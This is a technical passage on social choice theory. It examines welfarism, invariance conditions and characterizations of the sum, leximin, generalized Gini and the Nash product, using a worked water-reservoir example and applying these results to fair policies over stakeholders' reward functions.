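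Roberts's theorem adds something only for rules that lack full continuity. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that, on an unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and continuity across profiles imply Pareto indifference. If x and y have the same vector and everyone's value for x rises slightly, x ranks above y by weak Pareto. As the increase shrinks to zero, continuity implies that x ranks at least as high as y. The same argument with x and y exchanged shows that y ranks at least as high as x, so they tie.

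*A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) applies weak Pareto, independence and continuity to household solar power. When solar panels could produce more than a local grid can carry, the operator has to limit some households' output. Each set of limits gives a vector of household utilities, and the three conditions lead to a welfare function for the operator to maximize. The paper's version of continuity already implies Pareto indifference. This continuity condition requires a strict ranking of x over y to hold for any other options with sufficiently similar vectors. If x and y had the same vector, they could be swapped, and y would also have to rank above x, which is a contradiction.

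Matt and colleagues use weak Pareto to reject some popular measures of fairness. Minimizing the Gini index, a measure of inequality, favours utilities of (1, 1) over (2, 1), although one household is better off under (2, 1) and neither is worse off. This example violates only strong Pareto, since the second household gains nothing, but the index also favours (1, 1) over (3, 2), which violates weak Pareto because both households are better off under (3, 2). Generalized Gini avoids the problem because it takes into account the values themselves as well as their inequality.

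Matt and colleagues consider different households' utilities incomparable, so they then relax independence. They adopt the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which measures each household's gain over a fallback as a share of its largest possible gain and maximizes the smallest share. Under this rule, a new option can change the ranking of two existing options by raising a household's largest possible gain.

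### Neutrality within a single profile

Strong neutrality extends a judgement from one profile to another. Paul Samuelson, like Little, argued that welfare economics needs a ranking only for the preferences people actually have. If he is right, binary independence is pointless, because it only compares profiles.

Pareto indifference alone still gives a form of neutrality within each profile. Suppose that x and a have the same vector in some profile, and that y and b also share a vector. Pareto indifference ranks x equal to a and y equal to b, so by transitivity x and y must be ranked the same way as a and b. Morreau and Weymark state the general result, which Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark proved in 1990, that Pareto indifference alone is equivalent to the existence of an ordering of vectors for each profile. The result holds on any domain, but the ordering may change from one profile to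 the next, for example from the sum to leximin.

We may learn very little about an actual ranking from this result. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, point out that Pareto indifference imposes no restriction if no two options have the same vector. The water authority could rank its three policies alphabetically. Since A, B and C have different vectors, the ordering that puts (4, 4) first, (9, 2) second and (3, 7) third reproduces this ranking, and the authority counts as welfarist without looking at the values.

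Single-profile theorems therefore need a rich set of alternatives. Kemp and Ng, and separately Parks, developed the approach in 1976. In Robert Pollak's 1979 version, alternatives are grouped so that those within a group differ only in how much of some good each person gets. People care only about their own share. Their preferences stay fixed, but the rule must accept every set of utility functions that represents those preferences. D'Aspremont and Gevers explain that any three vectors can then occur together, so strong neutrality again yields a single ordering. Samuelson's objection has less force here, because only the numbers that represent people's preferences change. A critic can still ask why a ranking based on one set of numbers should constrain a ranking based on another.

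### Rights and other facts outside the vector

Sen's main objection is that welfarism ignores morally important differences between options with the same vector. In his best-known example, person 1 is poor and hungry and person 2 is rich. We can leave things as they are, transfer food from person 2 to person 1, or let person 1, who is a sadist, torture person 2:

| | No change | Food transfer | Torture |
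|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Person 2 | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The food transfer raises both the total and the minimum, so it is an improvement under the sum, maximin and most rules that give priority to the worse-off. By Pareto indifference, torture must be just as good. Sen concludes that we should reject Pareto indifference, and therefore welfarism.

Blackorby and colleagues reply that the numbers are implausible, because torture does not make up for hunger and losing some food is not as bad as being tortured. A law that permitted torture would also do great harm beyond these two people. These are good reasons to distrust our intuitions about the example, but they don't fit well with the welfarism theorem, for which Blackorby and colleagues assume that a rule must handle every possible profile. They defend including unlikely profiles, so they cannot exclude Sen's for being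 unlikely.

Their second reply is more persuasive. Anyone who ranks the food transfer above torture must call the transfer an improvement even though it makes nobody better off. If torture gave (71, 81) instead of (70, 80), both people would be better off with torture, so ranking the food transfer higher would violate even weak Pareto.

Weak welfarism allows a rule that ranks policies by the sum and breaks ties against torture. This rule would satisfy binary independence and weak Pareto and would choose the food transfer in Sen's table, but it would choose torture at (71, 81). Few people who object to torture at (70, 80) would change their minds if each person had one more unit, which suggests that a tie-breaker does not capture their objection.

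Rights raise a similar problem. In an example that Blackorby and colleagues adapt from Sen, two friends each have a right to decide whether they themselves go to a violent film. The values are (2, 3) if only person 1 goes, (1, 2) if only person 2 goes and (3, 1) if neither goes. Person 1 would rather neither went than go alone, so "neither" ranks above "only person 1". Person 2 would rather go alone than have neither go, so "only person 2" ranks above "neither". By transitivity, "only person 2" ranks above "only person 1". The two rights therefore conflict with weak Pareto, because both friends are better off if only person 1 goes.

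Changing the numbers makes the rights conflict directly with neutrality. Suppose the values are (1, 5) whichever friend goes alone and (3, 1) if neither goes. The same two rights still put "only person 2" above "only person 1", but both options now have the vector (1, 5), so Pareto indifference requires a tie.

Blackorby and colleagues answer that rights should depend on the profile. We usually let people decide whether to see a film because the decision affects them much more than it affects anyone else. In both profiles, each friend's welfare depends heavily on what the other does, so that reason doesn't apply. This resolves the conflict for anyone who values rights for their effects on welfare, but someone who thinks person 2 may go to the cinema however much person 1 minds will not accept it.

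### Letting the other facts vary

The standard theorem holds non-welfare facts fixed, which might seem to bias it against rules that use them. *Multi-Profile Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2004) therefore extends each profile to include other facts about every option, such as whether the press is free or whether a particular person works hard. Its version of binary independence applies only if two profiles match in the values and these facts at the two options being compared, so a rule may use the facts.

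They prove that a rule must still ignore the facts if it also satisfies Pareto indifference and accepts every combination of values and facts. With four options, the proof resembles the one above. Let z have the same vector as x, and w the same vector as y, but with different facts. Pareto indifference ranks x equal to z and y equal to w, so x and y are ranked the same way as z and w. Now give x the same facts as z, and y the same facts as w. Binary independence keeps the ranking of z and w fixed, and by Pareto indifference x and y must again be ranked the same way. The ranking of x and y is therefore unchanged, even though the facts about them are completely different.

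The result depends on facts and values varying freely. Blackorby and colleagues give an example with only two possible assignments of facts to four options. Every option's facts differ between the two assignments, so binary independence places no constraint on how the ranking under one relates to the ranking under the other. A rule can use the sum under the first and a Gini rule under the second while meeting every condition except the unrestricted domain.

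This approach also gives a better argument for anonymity. The usual condition exchanges people's utilities but leaves the other facts in place, so someone who thinks that hard work deserves extra weight has a reason to reject it. Blackorby and colleagues exchange the facts along with the utilities, provided the same facts are possible for everyone. This weaker condition allows hard work to count while ruling out any weight for a person's name. Together with the other conditions, it still leads to an ordering that treats everyone alike.

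Morreau and Weymark identify the key premise, which is that Pareto indifference applies to options with the same values even if other facts about them differ. If it applied only when those facts were also the same, each set of facts could have its own ordering of vectors. Morreau and Weymark are concerned with facts about how to measure welfare, but Sen could make the same restriction for facts about torture and rights. The theorem therefore does not refute Sen, but it shows that he must limit Pareto indifference, as he proposed to do, because making independence sensitive to other facts is not enough to let those facts affect how options are ranked.

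Another response is to broaden what the numbers measure. Sen observed that people in desperate circumstances may learn to want very little, so satisfied desires can be a poor measure of welfare. Blackorby and colleagues recommend a broad account of welfare that includes health, liberty, autonomy and good relationships. Nebel goes further and notes that a coordinate could also record which of a person's rights a policy respects or how deserving that person is. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't determine how much a violated right counts, so someone has to decide that separately.

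The choice of coordinates affects how policies are ranked. Suppose the water authority considers a fourth policy, D, which gives farmers and residents the same values as A, (4, 4), but dries out a wetland. Every neutral rule ranks A and D equally. If D instead gives (4.1, 4.1), every rule that satisfies weak Pareto ranks it above A, however badly it damages the wetland.

The authority could add the wetland as a third stakeholder, with A = (4, 4, 5) and D = (4, 4, 1), so that A dominates D. It would then need a reward function for the wetland, and an anonymous rule would give the wetland the same standing as the farmers. Some harms also require a change to the model. If a policy is harmful because it breaks an earlier promise to the residents, the model's state must record the promise before any reward can depend on it.

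Alternatively, the authority could rule out harmful policies before ranking the rest. D'Aspremont and Gevers allow the set of alternatives to exclude options that violate legal or human rights. This avoids weighing the harm against other values, but many stochastic policies carry some chance of harm, so the authority must still decide how large a chance to accept.

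## What the numbers mean, and which rules survive a change of scale

Binary independence and strong neutrality restrict which numbers a rule may use to rank two policies, but not how it uses them. A rule that satisfies both may add the farmers' values to the residents', or compare them to find the smaller, even if the two sets of numbers have no common unit. Invariance conditions address this by specifying which changes to the numbers make no real difference and requiring the ranking to stay the same under all of them.

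For example, if today is warmer than yesterday in Celsius, it is also warmer in Fahrenheit. Likewise, if the temperature rose more on Monday than on Tuesday in Celsius, it also did in Fahrenheit. But today's temperature can be twice yesterday's in Celsius and not in Fahrenheit, so no conclusion about the weather should depend on that ratio.

### Which changes each rule survives

A change of numbers consists of one increasing function $\phi_i$ for each stakeholder. An ordering of value vectors is invariant under the change if, for all vectors $u$ and $v$,

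$$u \succsim v \iff (\phi_1(u_1), \ldots, \phi_n(u_n)) \succsim (\phi_1(v_1), \ldots, \phi_n(v_n)),$$

where $\succsim$ means "ranks at least as high as". It is enough to state the conditions for vectors because, by the welfarism theorem, a single ordering of vectors lies behind every strongly neutral rule.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004, *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*) and d'Aspremont and Gevers classify rules by which changes of scale leave their rankings unchanged. In the table, each $a$ can be any number and each $b$ any positive number. The last column gives a statement about the reservoir that stays true under every change in its row. The last two rows assume positive values.

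| Rule | Changes that never affect the ranking | Example of a comparison that remains true |
|---|---|---|
| One stakeholder's values decide | A separate increasing function for each stakeholder | The farmers prefer B to A |
| Maximin, leximin | One increasing function for everyone | The farmers are worse off under C than the residents are under A |
| Sum | $v_i \to a_i + b\,v_i$ (common scale, separate shifts) | From A to B, the farmers gain more than the residents lose |
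| Generalized Gini | $v_i \to a + b\,v_i$ (common scale and shift) | Both of the previous two |
| Power means | $v_i \to b\,v_i$ (common scale, fixed zero) | Under B, the farmers have 4.5 times as much as the residents |
| Nash product | $v_i \to b_i\,v_i$ (separate scales, fixed zeros) | The farmers have 2.25 times as much under B as under A |

Every row includes multiplying all values by the same positive number, so changing a unit that all stakeholders share never changes the ranking. Other changes affect some rules but not others. If we replace every value by its logarithm, maximin still ranks the policies A, C, B, but the sum's ranking changes from B, C, A to C, B, A, because ranking by the sum of logarithms is the same as ranking by the product of the original values. If we add 10 to every value, generalized Gini still ranks them C, B, A, but the power mean with $p = -1$ now puts B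 ahead of A, by 14.7 to 14.

### Multiplying the residents' values by ten

Suppose all the reservoir values are in thousands of euros, and an engineer rewrites the residents' values in hundreds. The vectors become A = (4, 40), B = (9, 20) and C = (3, 70), although nothing about the reservoir has changed.

| Rule | A | B | C | New ranking | Old ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 44 | 29 | 73 | C, A, B | B, C, A |
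| Maximin | 4 | 9 | 3 | B, A, C | A, C, B |
| Leximin (sorted vectors) | (4, 40) | (9, 20) | (3, 70) | B, A, C | A, C, B |
| Generalized Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 14.8 | 12.3 | 23.1 | C, A, B | C, B, A |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 7.3 | 12.4 | 5.8 | B, A, C | C, A, B |
| Nash product | 160 | 180 | 210 | C, B, A | C, B, A |

Only the Nash product keeps its ranking, because all three products increase by the same factor. This property is rescaling invariance.

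Much smaller factors can change the winner under other rules. If we multiply the residents' values by $k$, the sum chooses B when $k$ is below 1.2 and C when it is above. Maximin chooses C when $k$ is below 0.75, A when it is between 0.75 and 2, and B when it is above 2. Anyone who can choose the residents' unit without changing the farmers' can therefore make any of the three policies win under maximin.

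### Separate scales and zeros

Economists often derive a person's utilities from choices among gambles. If those choices satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, they determine the utilities except for the scale and the zero. We can then compare the sizes of that person's gains as well as rank the options. Arrow's impossibility result still holds with this extra information if utilities can't be compared between people.

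Suppose a rule accepts every profile over at least three alternatives, satisfies binary independence and weak Pareto, and gives the same result when each stakeholder's values are separately rescaled and shifted. Sen proved in 1970 that one stakeholder must then be a dictator.

Under binary independence, the ranking of A and B can use only two numbers per stakeholder, such as the farmers' 4 and 9. Take any other two numbers in the same order, say 2 and 300. The straight line that turns 4 into 2 and 9 into 300 slopes upwards, so a rescaling and a shift can turn the first pair into the second. If a stakeholder values both options equally, a shift is enough. The rule can therefore use only each stakeholder's order of A and B, as Arrow's condition requires, and Arrow's theorem then implies that there is a dictator. D'Aspremont and Gevers explain that comparing the sizes of two gains takes at least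 three values, but binary independence allows only two per stakeholder.

Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, quotes Sen's conclusion that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons". Baccelli also points out that, when every profile is possible, Arrow's independence condition is equivalent to binary independence together with invariance when each stakeholder's values are transformed by a separate increasing function. One can therefore accept binary independence but reject Arrow's condition on the grounds that stakeholders' values are comparable.

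Giving everyone the same zero doesn't avoid Sen's theorem if that zero is arbitrary. Suppose we add 1 to everyone's values, double the residents', subtract 1 from everyone's and then halve the residents'. The farmers' values are back where they started, but the residents' have gone up by 0.5. A rule that is invariant under each of these steps must also be invariant under separate shifts, so the theorem applies. The Nash product avoids it only because its zeros are fixed.

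### What singles out the sum and leximin

If we allow some comparisons between stakeholders, rules other than dictatorship become possible. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, on an unrestricted domain, the sum is the only rule that satisfies binary independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and an invariance condition. The invariance condition requires that the ranking stay the same when all stakeholders' values are multiplied by the same positive number and each stakeholder's values are shifted by a separate constant.

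The proof is adapted from one by the mathematician John Milnor. The vectors (9, 2) and (4, 7) have the same total. By anonymity, we can sort them into (2, 9) and (4, 7) without affecting their ranking. Invariance lets us subtract 2 from both first coordinates and 7 from both second coordinates, which leaves (0, 2) and (2, 0). Sorting these gives (0, 2) twice, so the original vectors must tie. The same steps work for any number of stakeholders. If one vector has a larger total, we can lower all its coordinates equally until the totals match. The lowered vector ties with the other one, and by Pareto the original ranks above both.

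Characterizing leximin requires a different invariance condition, that the ranking stays the same when one increasing function is applied to everyone's welfare levels. D'Aspremont and Gevers combine this condition with binary independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity. Separability requires the ranking to ignore the welfare levels of stakeholders who are indifferent among all the alternatives. Given the other conditions, minimal equity excludes only leximax, which works like leximin but starts with the best-off. The sum also satisfies separability and minimal equity, so the choice between the sum and leximin depends on the invariance condition.

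Policies B and C show why invariance under any common increasing function is so restrictive. Their sorted vectors are (2, 9) and (3, 7), so the worse-off stakeholder does better under C and the better-off stakeholder does better under B. An increasing function can leave 2, 3 and 7 unchanged and turn 9 into 9,000, so (3, 7) must compare with (2, 9000) just as it does with (2, 9). It can't tie with both, because strong Pareto ranks (2, 9000) above (2, 9), so it must rank above both or below both. An increasing function can also turn these four numbers into any other four in the same order. In conflicts of this kind, the rule must therefore always favor the worse-off stakeholder or always favor the better-off one, and minimal equity rules out always favoring the better-off. With more than two stakeholders, separability lets us ignore those who are indifferent.

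Maximin is continuous but violates strong Pareto, so a different theorem is needed to characterize it. Blackorby and Bossert state that anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity and invariance to applying the same increasing function to every value leave only rules that rank outcomes by the value at a fixed position, such as the worst-off or the second worst-off. Among these, only maximin satisfies a weak version of the Pigou–Dalton principle, in which a transfer must not lower an outcome's rank but need not raise it.

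Leximin compares only how well off stakeholders are, not how much they gain. D'Aspremont and Gevers think this gives it no real informational advantage over the sum once we allow comparisons between people at all. They regard a common scale and shift as the natural condition, since it permits comparisons of both levels and gains.

### Generalized Gini and the power means

In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Gevers found that giving all stakeholders' values a common scale and shift allows few additional rules if separability is still required. With three or more stakeholders, anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity and separability leave only leximin and rules that rank the option with the larger total higher whenever two totals differ.

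Generalized Gini is possible because it violates separability. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, from the lowest value to the highest, and a third stakeholder has the same value under A and B. If that value is 10, the sorted vectors are (4, 4, 10) for A and (2, 9, 10) for B, and B wins by 4.9 to 4.6. If it is 0, they are (0, 4, 4) and (0, 2, 9), and A wins by 1.6 to 1.5. The third stakeholder is indifferent in both cases, but their value changes the other two stakeholders' positions in the sorted vectors and therefore their weights. Binary independence permits this because the third stakeholder's values at A and B have changed.

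Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?*, credits John Weymark with proposing generalized Gini in 1981 and Udo Ebert with characterizing it in 1988. Ebert's conditions are anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity, the Pigou–Dalton principle, invariance under a common scale and shift, and rank-separability. Rank-separability requires that if two sorted vectors have the same value in some position, replacing it in both with another value that keeps that position doesn't change how the two vectors are ranked. In the example, the condition covers raising the third stakeholder's value from 10 to 20, but not lowering it to 0, because that would move it from last position to first.

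With two stakeholders, rank-separability is unnecessary and the proof takes only a few lines. By weak Pareto and continuity, the vector (0, 1) ties with some equal vector $(t, t)$, where $t$ is between 0 and 1. Now take any vector $(a, b)$ with $a < b$. We get it from (0, 1) by multiplying both coordinates by $b - a$ and adding $a$. By invariance, it must tie with the equal vector whose coordinates are both

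$$a + t(b - a) = (1 - t)\,a + t\,b.$$

This is a weighted sum with weight $1 - t$ on the worse-off stakeholder and $t$ on the better-off one. Anonymity extends the formula to vectors in which the first stakeholder is better off. Pigou–Dalton then requires the worse-off stakeholder's weight to be larger. The weights 0.7 and 0.3 in the reservoir example amount to judging (0, 1) as good as (0.3, 0.3).

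D'Aspremont and Gevers give another characterization, closer to that of the sum. They require the ranking of vectors to stay the same under separate shifts to the stakeholders' values only when those shifts keep the stakeholders in the same order from worst-off to best-off. For example, adding 5 to the better-off stakeholder's value in both (2, 9) and (3, 7) must not change how the two vectors rank. With anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity, this weaker condition leads to weighted sums of the sorted coordinates, and Pigou–Dalton again puts the larger weights on the worse-off.

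If stakeholders share a scale with a fixed zero, separability no longer rules out every compromise between the sum and leximin. Blackorby and Bossert report that, for three or more stakeholders, only sums of powers satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity, separability and invariance under a common rescaling. Each such rule adds $v^r$ for every non-negative value $v$ and $-\beta(-v)^r$ for every negative one, where $r$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. On non-negative vectors, it gives the same ranking as the power mean with $p = r$.

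### Separate scales with fixed zeros

Rescaling invariance is weaker than the condition in Sen's theorem because it does not require the ranking to stay the same when constants are added to the values. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) determines which continuous orderings satisfy rescaling invariance along with each version of Pareto. The answer depends on which vectors the rule must rank. A weighted product in the table has the form $v_1^{\alpha_1} \times \ldots \times v_n^{\alpha_n}$.

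| Values that can occur | With weak Pareto | With strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Weighted products, with no negative exponent and at least one positive | Weighted products with positive exponents |
| Positive or zero | Weighted products, as above | None |
| Any real number | One stakeholder's values decide | None |

Anonymity makes the exponents in the first row equal, which gives the Nash product. The Nash product violates strong Pareto if zeros are allowed, because (0, 1) and (0, 2) both have a product of 0 although the second stakeholder prefers (0, 2).

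Allowing negative values has a much larger effect. Weymark and Tsui's proof of the last row is long, but *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a shorter one. With two stakeholders, the proof begins by comparing every vector with (0, 0). Rescaling can turn any vector with signs (+, −) into any other with those signs, so they must all compare with (0, 0) in the same way. They can't all tie with it, because some are better for both stakeholders than others, so they are all above it or all below it. The same holds for signs (−, +).

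Suppose that every vector with one positive and one negative value ranks below (0, 0). Then so does (0, −1), because (1, −0.5) is better for both stakeholders and still ranks below (0, 0). By the same reasoning, $(-\delta, 0)$ ranks below (0, 0) for every positive $\delta$. By continuity, we can choose $\delta$ small enough for $(-\delta, 0)$ to rank above (0, −1), and then $\varepsilon$ small enough for $(0, -\varepsilon)$ to rank above $(-\delta, 0)$. But multiplying the second stakeholder's values by $\varepsilon$ in the first comparison preserves the ranking, so $(-\delta, 0)$ must also rank above $(0, -\varepsilon)$, which is a contradiction.

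A similar argument shows that vectors with mixed signs can't all rank above (0, 0). Vectors with one mixed pair of signs must rank above it and those with the other pair below, so a single stakeholder's sign determines every comparison with (0, 0). Suppose it is the first stakeholder's. If (2, 0) tied with (1, 0), halving both vectors repeatedly would make (1, 0) tie with (0.5, 0), and so on. By continuity, (2, 0) would then tie with (0, 0), which is impossible. Nebel uses rescaling and continuity again to show that the second stakeholder's values never matter.

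The theorem matters for reward functions that include penalties. If the residents' reward subtracts points for floods, a bad policy can give them a negative total. A continuous rule that must rank vectors with any combination of signs can satisfy both weak Pareto and rescaling invariance only by following one stakeholder's preferences.

### Changing the scale and changing the welfare

These theorems assume that an invariance condition correctly expresses what the numbers mean. Sen pointed out in 1977 that such conditions treat a change of unit and a real change in well-being alike. If everyone's numbers double, people may be twice as well off, or someone may have halved the unit. The ranking should not depend on the unit, but it might change with a real improvement.

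Morreau and Weymark illustrate this with a rule that uses the sum if everyone reaches an acceptable minimum under both options and maximin otherwise. Suppose that everyone's welfare falls by half, and then someone halves the unit of measurement:

| | Acceptable minimum | x | y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 25 | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | x |
| After welfare falls by half | 25 | (20, 35) | (25, 25) | y |
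| The same welfare in the smaller unit | 50 | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | y |

The value vectors in the first and third rows are the same, so binary independence requires the same ranking. But people are only half as well off in the third row, and one of them is below the minimum under x. It seems reasonable for the rule to rank the options differently there, but this violates binary independence if we ignore the unit.

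Morreau and Weymark propose recording the scales along with the values. Pareto indifference, independence and neutrality then apply only between profiles with the same scales, and invariance applies only when the scales change but welfare stays the same. Each set of scales has its own ordering of vectors, and a change of scale translates one ordering into another. Sakamoto compares this to converting currencies. At 100 yen to the dollar, incomes of (100, 500) in yen are worth the same as (1, 5) in dollars, so it would be wrong to apply Pareto to the bare numbers and rank the first higher.

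In the reservoir example, maximin compares $v_1$ with $v_2$ when both are in thousands of euros. If the residents' values are instead in hundreds, the translated rule compares $v_1$ with $v_2/10$, and the ranking is still A, C, B. In general, we can choose any ordering that meets the other conditions for one set of scales, and invariance then determines the orderings for all the others, so it no longer limits us to the sum, leximin or a dictator.

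This is a good reply to the complaint that maximin depends on an arbitrary choice of units, but it leaves open which ordering to start with. If the farmers' and residents' values come from separate surveys with unrelated scoring systems, anyone who applies maximin to the raw scores assumes that a score of 4 means the same in both. Translation preserves that assumption under every change of units, whether or not it was justified.

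### Whether stakeholders' values are comparable

Violating rescaling invariance is therefore a defect only if comparisons between stakeholders' values are meaningless. If they are meaningful, satisfying it can be a defect. Suppose that both columns are in euros and the residents' values are ten times as large as we thought. Moving from A to B then gains the farmers 5,000 euros and costs the residents 20,000 instead of 2,000. The sum now ranks A above B. The Nash product still ranks B above A, because the move still multiplies the farmers' value by 2.25 and halves the residents' value.

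Many economists have doubted that comparisons of welfare between people have a factual basis. Choices among gambles reveal how strong a person's preferences are relative to each other, but not whether they are stronger than someone else's. Arrow later considered judgements of "extended sympathy", such as that it is better to be oneself in one situation than someone else in another. Harsanyi and Rawls ask us to imagine choosing without knowing which person we will be. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that everyone who tries this will reach the same answer.

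The numbers need not measure welfare in this sense. D'Aspremont and Gevers suggest that the person making the comparison could choose a different measure for moral reasons, such as an index of basic goods. A water authority could count euros of damage or days without water. These units are comparable, although using them assumes that a euro matters as much to one household as to another. When a buyer weighs the cost, speed and safety of a vehicle, comparing coordinates expresses how much of one the buyer would give up for another, so doubts about comparing different people's minds don't apply.

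Another response is to avoid these comparisons by giving up binary independence. Baccelli accepts that this refutes a narrow version of the claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare. But he argues that weakening independence itself introduces comparisons between people, whether of welfare or of something else. The Borda count, for example, gives one place in my ranking the same weight as one place in yours, and that equal weighting still needs a justification.

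In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel reaches a related conclusion without assuming an invariance condition. He supposes that we can combine alternatives and add up a person's welfare from each, much as we can lay rods end to end and add their lengths. This gives each person a scale with a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit. Without comparisons between people, rules that satisfy Pareto and a weakened independence condition need not be dictatorial, but none of them is anonymous. Equal treatment therefore requires some way to compare people's welfare, even when each person's welfare can be measured on such a scale.

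The comparison doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the water authority believes that one unit for the residents is worth between 0.8 and 1.1 units for the farmers. Throughout this range, maximin chooses A and the sum chooses B. If the upper limit is 1.5 instead, maximin still chooses A, but the sum chooses C for any factor above 1.2, so the authority needs a better estimate before it can rely on the sum.

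## The combined axiom and the Nash product

A rule that satisfies rescaling invariance makes this estimate unnecessary, because its ranking does not depend on the exchange rate between the farmers' units and the residents'. If the rule also satisfies binary independence, strong neutrality, anonymity and Pareto, and all values are positive, it must be the Nash product. Two economists proved a result of this kind for lotteries in 1979, and Mandal and Gan adapted it to policies. Both versions combine binary independence, strong neutrality and rescaling invariance into a single axiom, which Mandal and Gan call "independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality".

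### Lotteries and a common worst state

Kaneko and Nakamura (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, assume that one social state, the origin, is among the worst states for everyone. Society ranks lotteries over social states, and each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Once we set everyone's utility at the origin to zero, each person's utilities are fixed except for their scale.

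The ratio of two utilities then has a meaning we could test by offering the person gambles. Suppose the reservoir values are utilities of this kind. The farmers' utilities are 4 for A and 9 for B, so they are indifferent between A for certain and a gamble that gives B with probability 4/9 and the origin otherwise. The residents' utilities are 4 for A and 2 for B, so they are indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or the origin. Doubling either group's utilities does not change these probabilities.

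With $x_0$ for the origin, the Nash social welfare function ranks a lottery $P$ at least as high as $Q$ exactly when

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(u_i(P) - u_i(x_0)\right) \ge \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(u_i(Q) - u_i(x_0)\right).$$

Nakamura and Kaneko prove that only the Nash product satisfies their four conditions: Pareto, anonymity, continuity and a form of independence that includes neutrality. The independence condition applies to a pair of lotteries in one profile and a pair in another. If each person's attitude to gambles between the two lotteries and the origin is the same in both cases, society must rank both pairs the same way.

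The origin is not one of the two lotteries being ranked, yet it affects their ranking. Osborne (1976), in *Irrelevant Alternatives and Social Welfare*, divides Arrow's condition into three parts: the ranking of a set of options depends only on individual tastes (individualism), only on orders of preference (ordinalism) and only on the options in the set (localism). Like Sen, he finds that giving up ordinalism alone still leads to an impossibility theorem. Relaxing localism as well avoids the impossibility, but even the smallest relaxation makes the ranking of two states depend on utilities for as many other states as there are people. Nakamura and Kaneko need only one other state because they assume that the same origin serves everyone.

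Their rule also relies on expected utility. *The ordinal Nash social welfare function* keeps the common origin but drops this assumption, and compares the probabilities at which people are indifferent. Suppose person 1 prefers x to y and finds y as good as a 50% chance of x, while person 2 prefers y and finds x as good as a 60% chance of y. Person 1 would take the larger risk to get the preferred option, so x wins. Suppose the same percentages hold for y and z, so y beats z. With expected utility, person 1 would find z as good as a 25% chance of x, person 2 would find x as good as a 36% chance of z, and x would beat z. Without expected utility, these two probabilities could be 33% and 30%. Then z would beat x, and the ranking would be a cycle. The rule therefore needs further conditions to guarantee a complete and transitive ranking.

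### Value ratios for policies

Mandal and Gan replace lotteries with policies and utilities with expected total rewards. Their fairness measure $W(\pi; \mathbf{r})$ gives each policy π a score that may depend on the whole list of reward functions, $\mathbf{r}$. They require strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity when policies are blended, and the combined axiom. The combined axiom applies to any two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ under $\mathbf{r}$ and any two policies $\tilde\pi_1$ and $\tilde\pi_2$ under other reward functions $\tilde{\mathbf{r}}$. If

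$$\frac{V^{\pi_1}(r_i)}{V^{\pi_2}(r_i)} = \frac{V^{\tilde\pi_1}(\tilde r_i)}{V^{\tilde\pi_2}(\tilde r_i)} \quad\text{for every stakeholder } i,$$

then $\pi_1$ must score at least as high as $\pi_2$ under $\mathbf{r}$ exactly when $\tilde\pi_1$ scores at least as high as $\tilde\pi_2$ under $\tilde{\mathbf{r}}$.

For the reservoir, dividing A's values by B's gives 4/9 for the farmers and 2 for the residents. Two policies with the vectors (8, 6) and (18, 3) have the same ratios, so under the combined axiom a rule that ranks B above A must also rank (18, 3) above (8, 6). The Nash product ranks B above A by 18 to 16, and (18, 3) above (8, 6) by 54 to 48. It satisfies the axiom for all positive vectors because the ratio of two policies' products is the product of the stakeholders' ratios.

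Mandal and Gan's uniqueness theorem holds if at least four actions are available in every state. Any measure that satisfies the four axioms must then have the form

$$W(\pi; \mathbf{r}) = \phi\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} V^{\pi}(r_i)\right)$$

for some increasing function $\phi$.

The combined axiom is a stronger demand on policies than on lotteries, although the two theorems look alike. Nakamura and Kaneko's rule takes preferences as input, and these have no unit, so no such rule could react to a change of unit. Mandal and Gan start from reward functions, whose values are numbers someone has chosen and may well be in euros for every stakeholder. A rule could use this common unit, but the combined axiom forbids it.

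### Three conditions in one

On positive vectors, the combined axiom is equivalent to binary independence, strong neutrality and rescaling invariance together.

*The combined axiom implies strong neutrality, binary independence and rescaling invariance.* If two pairs of policies have the same value vectors, they also have the same ratios, so the axiom requires the same ranking for both pairs. This is strong neutrality, which includes binary independence. The axiom also implies rescaling invariance, because if we multiply each stakeholder's reward function by a positive constant, the constant cancels in that stakeholder's ratio and the ranking stays the same.

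*The three conditions imply the combined axiom.* Suppose the vectors $u$ and $v$ have the same ratios as $u'$ and $v'$, so that $u_i/v_i = u'_i/v'_i$ for every stakeholder. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{u'_i}{u_i} = \frac{v'_i}{v_i} = b_i.$$

Multiplying each stakeholder's values by $b_i$ therefore turns $u$ into $u'$ and $v$ into $v'$. Under rescaling invariance, this does not change the ranking of the two policies. Any other two policies with the vectors $u'$ and $v'$ must then have the same ranking, by strong neutrality.

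Mandal and Gan limit rewards to between 0 and 1, and multiplying by a large $b_i$ might push rewards above 1. We can instead make the vectors match by only shrinking rewards. When $b_i$ is below 1, we multiply stakeholder $i$'s rewards in the first profile by $b_i$, and when it is above 1, we divide their rewards in the second profile by $b_i$.

A rule can violate the combined axiom in different ways:

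| Rule | Binary independence | Strong neutrality | Rescaling invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash product, with ties going to the policy in force | Yes | No | Yes |
| Borda count | No | No | Yes |

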